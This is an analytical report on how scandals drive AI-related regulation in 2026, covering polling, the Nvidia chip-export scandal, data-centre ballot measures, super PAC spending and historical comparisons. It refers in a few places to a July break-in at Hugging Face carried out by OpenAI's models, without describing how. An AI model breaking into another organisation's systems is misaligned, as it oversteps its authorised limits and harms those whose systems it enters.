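In September an AP-NORC poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". The AP gave no earlier result for the same question, so the poll shows how widespread concern was after the break-in but not whether it had changed. Even a rise would have been hard to attribute to the break-in alone, because Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay also came in September.

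Message tests measure the effect of the story itself more directly. The polling firm Engagious ran focus groups on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a script on AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script quoted warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei to make catastrophic risk believable, which worked fairly well with liberals and badly with conservatives. The second script replaced those quotations with a plain account of the Hugging Face break-in, and participants who might have dismissed future dangers as scaremongering now found them plausible.

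Most of the August participants had never heard of the break-in, even though it was three or four weeks old and Congress was writing letters about it. It was not a focusing event for them until a moderator described it. Learning of it then seems to have brought out something like Key's latent opinion.

The result needs some caution because focus groups are small and participants hear a story without interruption or reply, which rarely happens in politics. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, and some of the gain may have come from those changes. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber and openly acknowledged that the dangers sounded like Hollywood. Participants in the first round had already backed all six proposed rules, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the story did not create the support for regulation. Conservatives in both rounds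 liked particular rules better than "more regulation" in general.

### The Nvidia scandal and the chip-export bills

The scandal that moved Congress furthest in 2026 was about chip sales to China and had little to do with how AI systems behave. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI models, and since 2022 the United States has limited which of them China may buy. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip.

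On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials regarded Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed, as a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer already accused of helping to get restricted chips to China. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned on 12 November. Nvidia lost about a trillion dollars in market value within days. According to Lau and colleagues, the board reinstated him eleven days after he resigned, under pressure from Trump and Vice President Vance.

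He told Congress that he had never believed Alice Huang was a spy, and that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article, reports that he accepted, after nearly twelve hours of private questioning on 1 December, that some restricted chips had reached China. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Gregory Allen, a technology analyst and former Defense Department official, said that billions of dollars' worth of the chips had reached China.

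Congress already had bills on the subject. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to give American buyers first claim on advanced chips, but Nvidia and the White House got his measure removed from the defence bill. Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against it. In January 2026 a House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), but it was still not law at the time of the scandal.

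Three chip bills had cleared their last committee obstacle within five weeks of the first report. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to include the bills in the annual defence package, shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Jensen Huang.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line, which is a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips in foreign data centres.
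- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips after they leave the country.
- The MATCH Act would further limit the chip-making machines that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML can sell to China.

The bills changed little in these last negotiations, though the industry won some concessions. A version of the AI OVERWATCH Act circulating in November would have made the ban permanent. An earlier draft of the MATCH Act would also have forbidden ASML and others to service machines already in China, but they will now be able to ask for American permission to do so.

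The scandal resembles the GM case more than the break-in at Hugging Face. The affair revealed nothing about how many chips reached China, just as GM's detectives revealed nothing about the Corvair, but it ruined the standing of the person who had argued most effectively against controls. It also led reporters and members of Congress to look harder at chip sales to China. A House committee chairman released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, including 150,000 for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then.

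The chip bills had advantages over the frontier-safety bills. They grew out of an older dispute with China, on which Republicans and Democrats largely agreed, and they could be included in a defence package that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Republican leaders also had a reason to settle the terms before Democrats took over in January. The cost to Nvidia may be smaller than it would have been a year earlier, because the company had already told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia had also announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software for locating chips, although an industry group it belongs to had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

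The administration also acted under its existing powers. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted computing power abroad, and it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. A later administration could reverse such steps, as happened with the drilling rules adopted after Deepwater Horizon, and the three bills would make that harder. As of 4 December both chambers had yet to vote on the defence package, and the White House could still lobby for changes.

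## The 2026 US midterm elections: public anger without a disaster

The drug law of 1962 and the Oil Pollution Act each followed a disaster that shocked the country. In November 2026 American voters turned against a rich industry without any such disaster. They were angry about data centres, the large computing facilities where companies train and run AI models. They expected the facilities to raise their electricity bills and did not want one nearby. Only a year earlier, Reason had called the subject "a practical non-issue". By May 2026 seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre in their community, according to a Gallup survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

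On 3 November, halfway through President Trump's term, Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. Voters in ten states also decided dozens of local measures on data centres, and supporters of restrictions won nearly all of them. A diffuse public had beaten a concentrated interest over a steady cost, an outcome we would not expect from Olson's argument.

### Forty-six local votes out of forty-seven

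*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counted 47 local measures. The side favouring restrictions won 46, with a median vote share of about 77 per cent. Other counts are lower (Reason has 41, with two defeats), perhaps because Lundry included nine measures that did not name data centres.

In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but about 80 per cent of voters still chose to overturn each one.

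| What voters decided | Measures | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory questions on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| A specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halts | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Procedures, such as a public vote on large developments | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set conditions for tax breaks and passed with 87 per cent of the vote. The only measure to fail was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. The rule did not mention data centres.

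Only about 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures, an average of roughly 5,500 on each, while Ohio's Senate race alone drew about 4.6 million votes. The places that voted were also not typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where people have already organised. The results are good evidence of how towns vote on data centres, but weaker evidence of how much the issue mattered to voters elsewhere.

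### What the exit poll measured

Most commentators turned to the exit poll for that. The main television networks and the Associated Press shared a single survey in 2026, run by the polling company SSRS (2026), so the figures that NBC, CBS and the AP published are not independent of one another. SSRS interviewed people at polling places and also by mail, phone, text and online. Nearly 80,000 people answered the main questions, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), but some other questions went to only about half of them.

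In NBC's survey, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor (23 per cent) or a major factor (33 per cent) in their vote for Congress. On the same measure, government corruption reached 90 per cent, the cost of living 89, the war in Iran 74 and immigration enforcement 73. Voters could evidently rate several issues highly, so a majority for one does not make it the main issue. The survey also found 76 per cent opposed to a data centre in their community, including 87 per cent of Democrats, 78 per cent of independents and 62 per cent of Republicans.

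News organisations also described the question differently. Lundry gives NBC's question as "AI and data centers", while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers". If the CBS version is closer to what voters saw, the 56 per cent mostly reflects views on buildings, not AI models.

A separate poll by the firm TrueDot shows how much question wording can matter. TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October and randomly split them in half. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked how much only if they said yes. Just 33 per cent of the second half reported any influence. The 24-point gap is far larger than chance would produce. In the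 same survey, 3 per cent named data centres as their most important issue, which ranked 14th out of 15 issues.

OpenAI paid for this poll and had an interest in a low number, which is a reason to be careful with the 3 per cent, although an NBC poll in October found the same figure for the most important issue facing the country. The funding is a weaker reason to doubt the experiment, because the company's interest can't explain a difference between two random halves of one sample. Neither wording shows what moved votes, since people often misjudge their own reasons.

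### What the super PACs bought

A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs focused on AI, with opposite goals.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | The investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei |
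| Reported spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own figures |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

These totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from Federal Election Commission records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, in which a party's voters choose its candidate. They spent $21.3 million of that on a single contest in New York, where Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat. He lost in June.

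Leading the Future claimed Bores's defeat as a victory, but it had spent only about $8 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. The win also weakened the network's support. Many OpenAI employees objected, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and the network's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again.

By late October only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. Observers told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. That could be true alongside the network's own explanation, reported in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*,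 that money does more in a primary, where voters know less about the candidates.

Leading the Future's success rate of about 85 per cent means little, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates competitive races from the rest for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which boasted a success rate of about 92 per cent. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

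In the general election, the AI networks spent the most on supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Reports of the amount range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million, probably because they count different allied committees. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements calling her "Data Center Darline", and Graham lost.

The public also had money on its side. Newsweek reports that Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, more than twice what Leading the Future spent in total. In Wilson's terms, the Democratic Party acted as the entrepreneur. It had its own reason to pay for the message, so voters did not have to organise nationally.

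### Did AI decide any races?

Republicans would probably have lost many seats in any case. The president's party usually does badly in midterms, and CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump. Most voters said that his tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran had been wrong. Independents favoured Democrats for the House by 56 per cent to 39. Campaign spending unrelated to AI policy also did badly. Elon Musk spent $205 million on the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, who lost by about 12 points, and the five candidates on whom the Republicans' main Senate fund spent most all lost, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

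Newsweek argued for a closer link. It had scored every member of Congress from 1, an AI "skeptic", to 5, a "booster", and found that most of the defeated incumbents were boosters. It also wrote that two of five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40 per cent. The figure reaches 60 only if Graham is counted as a third, and Newsweek mentions her for the AI money she received, not for her score. One of the original two, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was apparently a House member running for an open seat, not a sitting senator.

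The House figure, 13 of 15 defeated Republicans, does come to 87 per cent. But Newsweek counted on 4 November, before every race had a result, and gave no figure for the Republicans who won. If 85 per cent of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 13 boosters among 15 defeated Republicans even if a high score had no effect on anyone's chances. When most of the defeated members come from one party, they will tend to share the views common in that party. On data centres, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

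Better evidence would compare candidates within a party. Reason reports one such comparison, in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats with less of a contrast to advertise. Alternatively, candidates in harder races may have run more of these advertisements. However, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers for Talking Points Memo, reports an August poll of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party loyalty. Anger about prices alone might lead someone to do both, though.

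The issue changed very little among committed Republicans. Most of them opposed a local data centre, but 93 per cent still voted Republican for the House.

Anger about data centres could have mattered in a close race. In Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about 223,000 votes after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". If 112,000 people, about one voter in forty, switched from Husted to Brown because of data centres, their votes would account for the whole margin. Nobody can show that they did, and the cost of living could just as easily have moved as many.

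### A known site, a bill and a ballot

In the worked example of ten firms and 100 million people, the rule was worth 5 dollars to each person, too little to justify spending an evening on it. A household that expects a data centre to add 10 dollars a month to its electricity bill has 120 dollars a year at stake, and perhaps the value of its house as well. It also knows where the building will go and who its neighbours are. Local opponents are therefore closer to one of Olson's small groups, and in a small town a few volunteers can collect enough signatures to force a vote.

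People are more likely to oppose data centres closer to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey residents split evenly on data centres nationally, 40 per cent to 40, but 52 per cent opposed them in their state and 65 per cent in their own town.

Electricity bills were the most common worry in the TrueDot poll, at 23 per cent, ahead of harms from AI at 15 per cent. In a University of Houston poll, 76 per cent of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their bill. These polls measured expectations, not the actual effect of data centres on prices. But bills had been rising for most households anyway, and data-centre construction gave people something to blame. Lundry argues that voters can't reject grocery prices but can reject "a 200-acre campus next to the subdivision".

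The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had none of these features. Most of the participants in the August focus groups had never heard of it. Nobody received a bill for it, and households could not tell whether they were more exposed than their neighbors. There was also nothing to vote on, whereas people in Wilmington could cancel a rezoning on a ballot they were already filling in.

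Some of the anger was about being ignored. In the TrueDot poll, 28 per cent said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 per cent who cited the data centres themselves. That complaint could spread to AI more generally, since few people feel they were consulted about it.

### What the vote means for rules on AI models

A town that bans a data centre does not change how a company tests or releases its models. The company can build somewhere else, although enough bans would make computing power scarcer and more expensive.

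Quinnipiac University's September poll, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), is the strongest evidence of support for rules on AI itself. In it, 71 per cent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. "Guardrails" could mean anything from protecting children to inspecting laboratories, and people who prefer such candidates may still base their votes on other issues.

The election may have helped more by changing who sits in Congress and what its members fear. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, won House seats with help from Public First. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective predicted that members would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of pro-AI spending, according to a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit. South Carolina gives them some reason to think so, though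 Bores's defeat suggests that the spending may still be a threat in primaries. The industry also cannot count on the candidates it helped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

Even if members of Congress no longer fear a super PAC, a bill on AI models needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Democrats had 54 seats on the morning after the election, with Mississippi still undecided. Trump could also veto the bill.

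Congress moved faster on electricity costs than on frontier AI safety. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill on construction permits that would also direct the federal energy regulator to protect customers from costs caused by data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senators had introduced the bill in September, and it still needed a final vote. Frontier-safety bills were still in committee. If the permitting bill passes, members of both parties will be able to tell voters that they acted on data centres without having voted on how companies build or test AI models.

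## What the cases share, where they differ, and what wider evidence shows

The table compares ten American disasters and scandals from 1962 to 2022. The times run from when the public learned of the event to the day a President signed a law, except for PFAS, where an agency set the limits.

| Case | Harm | Time to a federal law | Was a bill waiting? | Who got the blame | Did the parties split? | What remained ten years later |
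|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1962 | 17 American births with defects | 3 months | Yes | Merrell | No | All the main rules |
| GM's detectives, 1966 | About 47,000 road deaths a year | 6 months | Yes | General Motors | No | The law and its standards |
| Santa Barbara, 1969 | No deaths, 3–4 million gallons of oil | 11 months | In part | Union Oil, the Interior Department | No | The law, which courts had strengthened |
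| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | No deaths, 11 million gallons | 17 months | Yes | Exxon | No | Double hulls, higher liability |
| DuPont's files on PFOA, 2001 | Probable link with six diseases | 23 years | No | DuPont | An agency decided | Too early to tell |
| Enron and WorldCom, 2001–02 | Investors' losses | 8 months | Yes | Executives, auditors | At first | Most of it, with exemptions for smaller firms |
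| Financial crisis, 2008 | Bank failures, public bailouts | 22 months | No | The banks | Yes | Much of it, after a retreat in 2018 |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 deaths, 210 million gallons | No comprehensive law | No | BP, its regulator | Yes | Agency rules, which a later administration loosened |
| Facebook's surveys, 2021 | Disputed harm to teenagers | None after 5 years | Several, with no agreement | Facebook | More by chamber than by party | Too early to tell |
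| FTX, 2022 | Billions of customers' dollars | 32 months, on stablecoins | Yes | Sam Bankman-Fried | Yes, over the cause | Too early to tell |

The number of deaths is a poor predictor of the response. Cars killed tens of thousands of Americans a year for decades before Congress required safety standards for them, which it did within six months of GM's apology to a critic. The number of American children harmed by thalidomide was smaller than the number of people who died on the roads in an average day. The worst of the three oil spills led to the least legislation.

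Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, a profile with summaries of his books, reports that a problem gets more attention when a disaster does more damage and when it receives more news coverage. But the internal politics of a field, such as earthquakes or nuclear power, can make a large difference to what happens next. So a bigger disaster probably does more to draw attention to a problem than to get a law passed.

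Having a bill already drafted separates the successes from the failures better than having a company to blame, which people had in all ten cases. In all five cases where a law passed within 17 months, someone had already drafted at least part of it, and in the three cases with nothing ready, the response took longer or never came. The exceptions are FTX and Facebook, where Congress had bills but could not agree on one that addressed the scandal.

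The same five laws passed almost without opposition, but final votes exaggerate agreement. Ninety House members voted against the mild accounting bill of April 2002, and only three voted against the much stricter one in July. Members who expect to lose have little reason to go on record against a popular law, so some of the consensus was a result of the scandal rather than a second condition for success.

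The time from scandal to law also depends on which event one counts from. The thalidomide law came 3 months after the *Washington Post*'s front-page story, but more than 10 months after Widukind Lenz linked the drug to birth defects. Sarbanes-Oxley came 8 months after Enron's collapse and 34 days after WorldCom's. People who describe these cases tend to count from the last event before the law, which makes scandals seem to lead to laws faster than they do.

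Near-unanimous laws have also lasted better. Republicans opposed Dodd-Frank from the start and loosened it once they held power. But four of the five quick laws date from before 1991, when the parties were closer together, so we can't tell from ten cases whether having a bill already waiting, the consensus or the period mattered most.

### Disasters that no law followed

A more serious defect of the list is that most of its cases are famous because a law followed. Suppose there were 200 shocking events and ten led to laws. Suppose also that a bill was waiting in all ten of those cases and in 110 of the other 190. A historian who studied only the ten laws would find a waiting bill every time. Yet only ten of the 120 events with a bill waiting, or one in twelve, led to a law.

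In this made-up example the bill still matters, because no event without a bill led to a law. Famous successes can therefore suggest what a law needs to pass, but they can't show how often disasters lead to laws, which is what somebody waiting for a disaster would want to know.

Waiting bills are common. Taeku Lee gives the example of food safety in an interview with Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (Simon, *In wake of public outrage, professor sees hope for democracy*). Congress had considered about 200 food safety bills, all of which had died, before Upton Sinclair described the meat-packing industry in 1906. According to Lee, beef sales in the United States halved almost at once, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed a law within months. The drop in sales may have mattered as much as the public's anger, since it gave the meat packers their own reason to want a government inspector's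 stamp.

Three Mile Island is the best-known American disaster that scholars count as a failure to change policy. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Pennsylvania plant partly melted down. Nobody died, and the building held in nearly all the radioactive material. Birkland contrasts the accident's intangible effects with the oil on Alaska's beaches. According to student notes on his work, hosted by MIT OpenCourseWare, people mobilise less readily when an event's harm is spread out, when experts describe it as a probability, and when the cause is a complicated technical fault. The accident became a rallying cry for an already strong movement, according to the notes, but "had no real effect on policy".

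Others disagree. *Three Mile Island* (2019), a history of the accident, calls it the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* finds that the accident changed the focus of federal legislation and standards between 1979 and 1985. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, introduced new training standards for operators, and the government tightened inspections and overhauled the licensing procedure. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on a forum about effective charity, even treats the accident as a case in which the public successfully demanded legislation.

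Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. The clearest changes came from a regulator that already had the power to make them, as they did after Deepwater Horizon. Both accidents are successes if stricter agency rules count, but failures if only a major new statute does. Anyone who claims that disasters do or don't change policy needs to define success before counting cases.

People also tend to credit Three Mile Island with ending reactor construction in the United States. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, point out that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, when the industry was already in serious difficulty. The accident may have caused some of the remaining 60 per cent, but projects that were already losing money might have ended anyway.

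The same accident had different effects abroad. Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980, and its parliament then resolved to close every reactor by 2010, a deadline it later abandoned. France kept building reactors. *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power*, which compares Sweden, France and West Germany, starts from the theory that a shock may push an issue to the top of the agenda, but public opinion, elections and immediate national interests decide what follows. West Germany and France, for example, faced the same rise in oil prices in the 1970s but had different amounts of coal.

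A more recent American rail safety bill failed despite having several of the advantages in the table. On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Three days later, officials burned off its cargo of vinyl chloride, a toxic gas, and the black cloud over the town was widely shown on the news. Ohio's two senators, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican J. D. Vance, introduced the bill within a month. It included a rule that rail unions had wanted for years, requiring at least two crew members on a freight train. Donald Trump backed it, and a Senate committee approved it that May, but neither chamber had voted on it when that Congress ended in January 2025. Railways had argued that the bill went well beyond the cause of the derailment, an overheated wheel bearing, and enough Republican senators agreed to prevent a floor vote.

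*Policy Shock* (2017), a volume edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, tries to explain why government responses to crises vary so much. Its ten case studies cover offshore oil, nuclear power and finance in several rich democracies. Some governments did little more than appear busy. Others reorganised agencies, required companies to disclose more or tightened standards. The editors see a crisis as a chance to learn, because it can reveal new evidence about a risk. They recommend permanent expert bodies that investigate causes and propose remedies.

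A permanent investigative body would have helped after Deepwater Horizon, when President Obama had to create a commission that reported only after Republicans had taken control of the House. But even a permanent body can be slow. The National Transportation Safety Board took nearly 17 months to adopt its findings on the East Palestine derailment.

### Does a scandal change what voters want?

Case studies are also a poor way to find out whether scandals change public opinion, because so much else happens at the same time. An experiment avoids this by choosing at random who reads about the scandal. For *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States early in 2020. They gave each person who came back for a second survey one of eight articles. Five described a real scandal at a big bank in the reader's own country,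 such as Wells Fargo's treatment of its customers. A control article described the ordinary business of a company outside banking, such as Office Depot.

Readers then said how far they agreed with six statements, for instance that bank executives who take excessive risks with jobs and the economy should face jail. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the strongest support for regulation. Across the six countries, each of the five scandal articles raised the average score by between 0.10 and 0.13. This is a small effect, since a rise of 0.10 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving up by a full point and nobody else moving.

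The five versions worked about equally well. One was a plain account, and the others quoted politicians of the left, quoted politicians of the right, blamed the close relations between banks and their regulators, or told the story of a particular victim. Lee told Grossmann that he had expected the victim's story to do best, but it raised the score by 0.11, compared with 0.10 for the plain account. Campaigners often put victims first, but this result suggests they may gain less from doing so than they think, at least when the scandal is about banks.

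In autumn 2020 the researchers repeated the test with a different bank in each country. The combined effect was again positive but only 0.06. The article had a clear effect in Australia, France and Britain, and none in Germany, Switzerland or the United States. Culpepper and colleagues blame the German result on the article they used and the American one on the approaching presidential election. If they're right about the election, a scandal's effect depends partly on what else people are arguing about at the time.

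Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, applied the method to technology companies. In March 2023 they surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. In a second survey ten days later, participants received either an article on Facebook and Cambridge Analytica or a neutral article about a retailer, and 3,986 people completed both surveys. The Facebook article raised support for regulating technology companies in all four countries, by 0.32 on a five-point scale in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. The American result surprised the researchers, who had expected people to protect an industry based in their own country.

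The article had a larger effect on salience, raising it by 0.44 points overall. Legislators should notice this more than a change in preferences, because a voter who favours regulation but doesn't care much about it is no threat to them. Readers in Germany and the United States also became more willing to sign petitions or contact their representatives, while the effects in France and Britain were too small to distinguish from chance.

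People on the left and right reacted about equally. After reading the article, the share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36 to 50 per cent among centrists and conservatives, and from 53 to 63 per cent among progressives. Some of these changes may have happened anyway. The comparison with the control group is more reliable, and it also shows no significant difference between how left and right reacted.

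Culpepper and colleagues attribute more than 99 per cent of the effect to anger, but this claim is weaker than the others because they could randomly assign only the articles, not the anger. Someone whom the article convinced that Facebook was dangerous would probably become both angrier and keener on regulation, and the whole change would then appear to be due to anger. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, so some readers may have been reacting to that rather than to the original misuse of data.

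The larger problem with both experiments is that everyone in the scandal group received the article. In ordinary life most people would have missed it or forgotten it within days, as most of the August 2026 focus groups had missed the break-in at Hugging Face. The experiments measure how a story affects people who see it, but the press decides how many people do.

Corporate scandals fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly, and Culpepper, Lee and Shandler propose loosening it. They would drop the requirements that the harm fall on a particular community and that officials and the public learn of it at the same time. An event would still have to be sudden and rare, and draw attention to a specific problem in a way that powerful people find hard to control. This definition would include the thalidomide scandal and the financial crisis. But it would also make it easier to classify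 an event as focusing after the fact because a law followed, which would bring back the selection problem.

### What representatives do when the news is elsewhere

If attention weakens an industry's influence, that influence should grow when attention fades. *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2024) tested this on the US House of Representatives, using 666 votes on bills from 2005 to 2018. It quotes Vin Weber, a former Republican congressman, who said that if nobody else cares much about an issue, "the special interest will get its way".

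To estimate what voters wanted on hundreds of bills, the researchers started with a list of the industries, unions and campaign groups that had supported or opposed each one. They then took the people in each district who had donated to any political campaign and sorted them by employer or by the cause they gave to. If a bill helped solar power, for example, they counted employees of solar companies and supporters of environmental groups as in favour, and employees of oil companies as against. When more than 62.5 per cent of these donors leaned one way, they treated that as the district's position. Representatives voted with it 74 per cent of the time.

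Representatives who received about $11,000 more from groups on the opposite side in the two years before the vote were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote against the district.

That figure alone proves little, because groups may give to politicians who already agree with them. So the researchers compared ordinary days with days when a disaster, terrorist attack or mass shooting dominated the news. They chose the deadliest 5 per cent of such events and left out any bill related to them. On 17 June 2015, for example, a gunman murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, and the next day the House voted to abolish a tax on medical devices. On days like that, the same additional money went with a 20.8-point rise, two and a half times as large. A long friendship between a donor and a congressman can't easily explain the difference, because neither controlled when these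 events happened.

Donations from groups that agreed with the district made no such difference, which also fits the idea that representatives take advantage of a distracted public. Party leaders seemed to do the same. When the opposing party held the Senate or the presidency, the House majority was more likely just after a shock to bring up bills on which its donors and voters disagreed.

Ethan Kaplan, Jörg Spenkuch and Haishan Yuan reached a similar result in a study of more than 1,500 bills between 2005 and 2017, summarised in the American Economic Association's *Under the cover of disaster* (2025). Representatives voted with their donors' positions about 80 per cent of the time in the three days before a natural disaster and about 86 per cent in the three days from its start, after which the rate returned to normal. Political coverage on television fell during the same three days, and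 local newspapers mentioned members of Congress less often.

The weakness of Balles and colleagues' work is that it infers what voters want from campaign donors, who are richer than most voters and may want different things. Their measure did closely track the results of California ballot measures and national surveys. Kaplan and colleagues avoid this problem by not estimating what voters want, but this means they can't say whether the donors and the voters disagreed.

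Both studies show that the effect of attention wears off quickly. In Downs's account the public loses interest over months, but here a few days of other news were enough. A disaster that weakens one industry may also help others, because a Congress under pressure over an oil spill gets less scrutiny on banking and medicine.

### Latent opinion, and where it runs out

Culpepper and Lee's *Billionaire Backlash* combines these ideas. In their account, many people in rich democracies think that governments listen to large companies rather than to them, and elections give them few chances to do anything about it. A scandal brings out this latent opinion, and a policy entrepreneur can then use it to advance a proposal.

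The book's most useful comparisons look at different responses to the same scandal. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency had obtained people's data from the big technology companies. The European Parliament was then working on a privacy law, and Culpepper told Grossmann that lobbyists were "amending the bill to death". After Snowden's revelations, the politicians reversed course and produced the General Data Protection Regulation, which Culpepper regards as the world's toughest privacy law. In Washington, privacy advocates inside the Obama administration had no draft ready. By the time they had one, the government was trying to repair its relations with the technology companies. The companies helped to weaken the proposal, and it died. The contrast supports the view that having a bill ready matters, although the American government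 also had a reason to stay quiet, because the scandal involved its own agency.

California shows one way to make a victory last. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, collected signatures for a ballot measure on privacy, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal made it likely to pass. In 2018 the legislature passed its own privacy law instead, partly because legislators could amend it later, and companies immediately began trying to weaken it. So in 2020 Mactaggart put a second measure to voters that allowed legislators to strengthen the rules but not to weaken them, and about 56 per cent voted for it. This protects the rules, at least inside California, from the steady erosion that Coffee described. According to Culpepper, the industry responded by promoting weaker laws elsewhere, including one in Virginia that Amazon wrote.

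The argument is weaker where people already follow their party's view, as with the 2015 reports on Exxon's climate research. Culpepper and Lee later had people in four countries read about the scandal. British, French and German readers became more supportive of climate regulation and came to think climate change more important. In the United States, Democrats wanted more regulation, Republicans did not change their views, and neither group came to think climate change more important. Race can have a similar effect. Lee told Simon that pollution by petrochemical companies had destroyed a historically Black town near Lake Charles, Louisiana, and that other people in the state paid little attention because of an "empathy wall" between the races.

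Culpepper and Lee's second explanation for the Exxon result is that Americans had less stored-up anger at oil companies than Europeans did. They say much the same of the Swiss, who trusted their banks more than people in the other five countries did and whose views did not clearly change after any article about banks. But the Facebook experiment is evidence against this explanation. After reading the article, people who were already angry with technology companies shifted their views by about 0.13 points, and people who were not shifted theirs by 0.32. The angriest may have had less room to move, since many already wanted strict regulation. Even so, if a scandal worked mainly by releasing existing anger, the angry group should have reacted at least as strongly.

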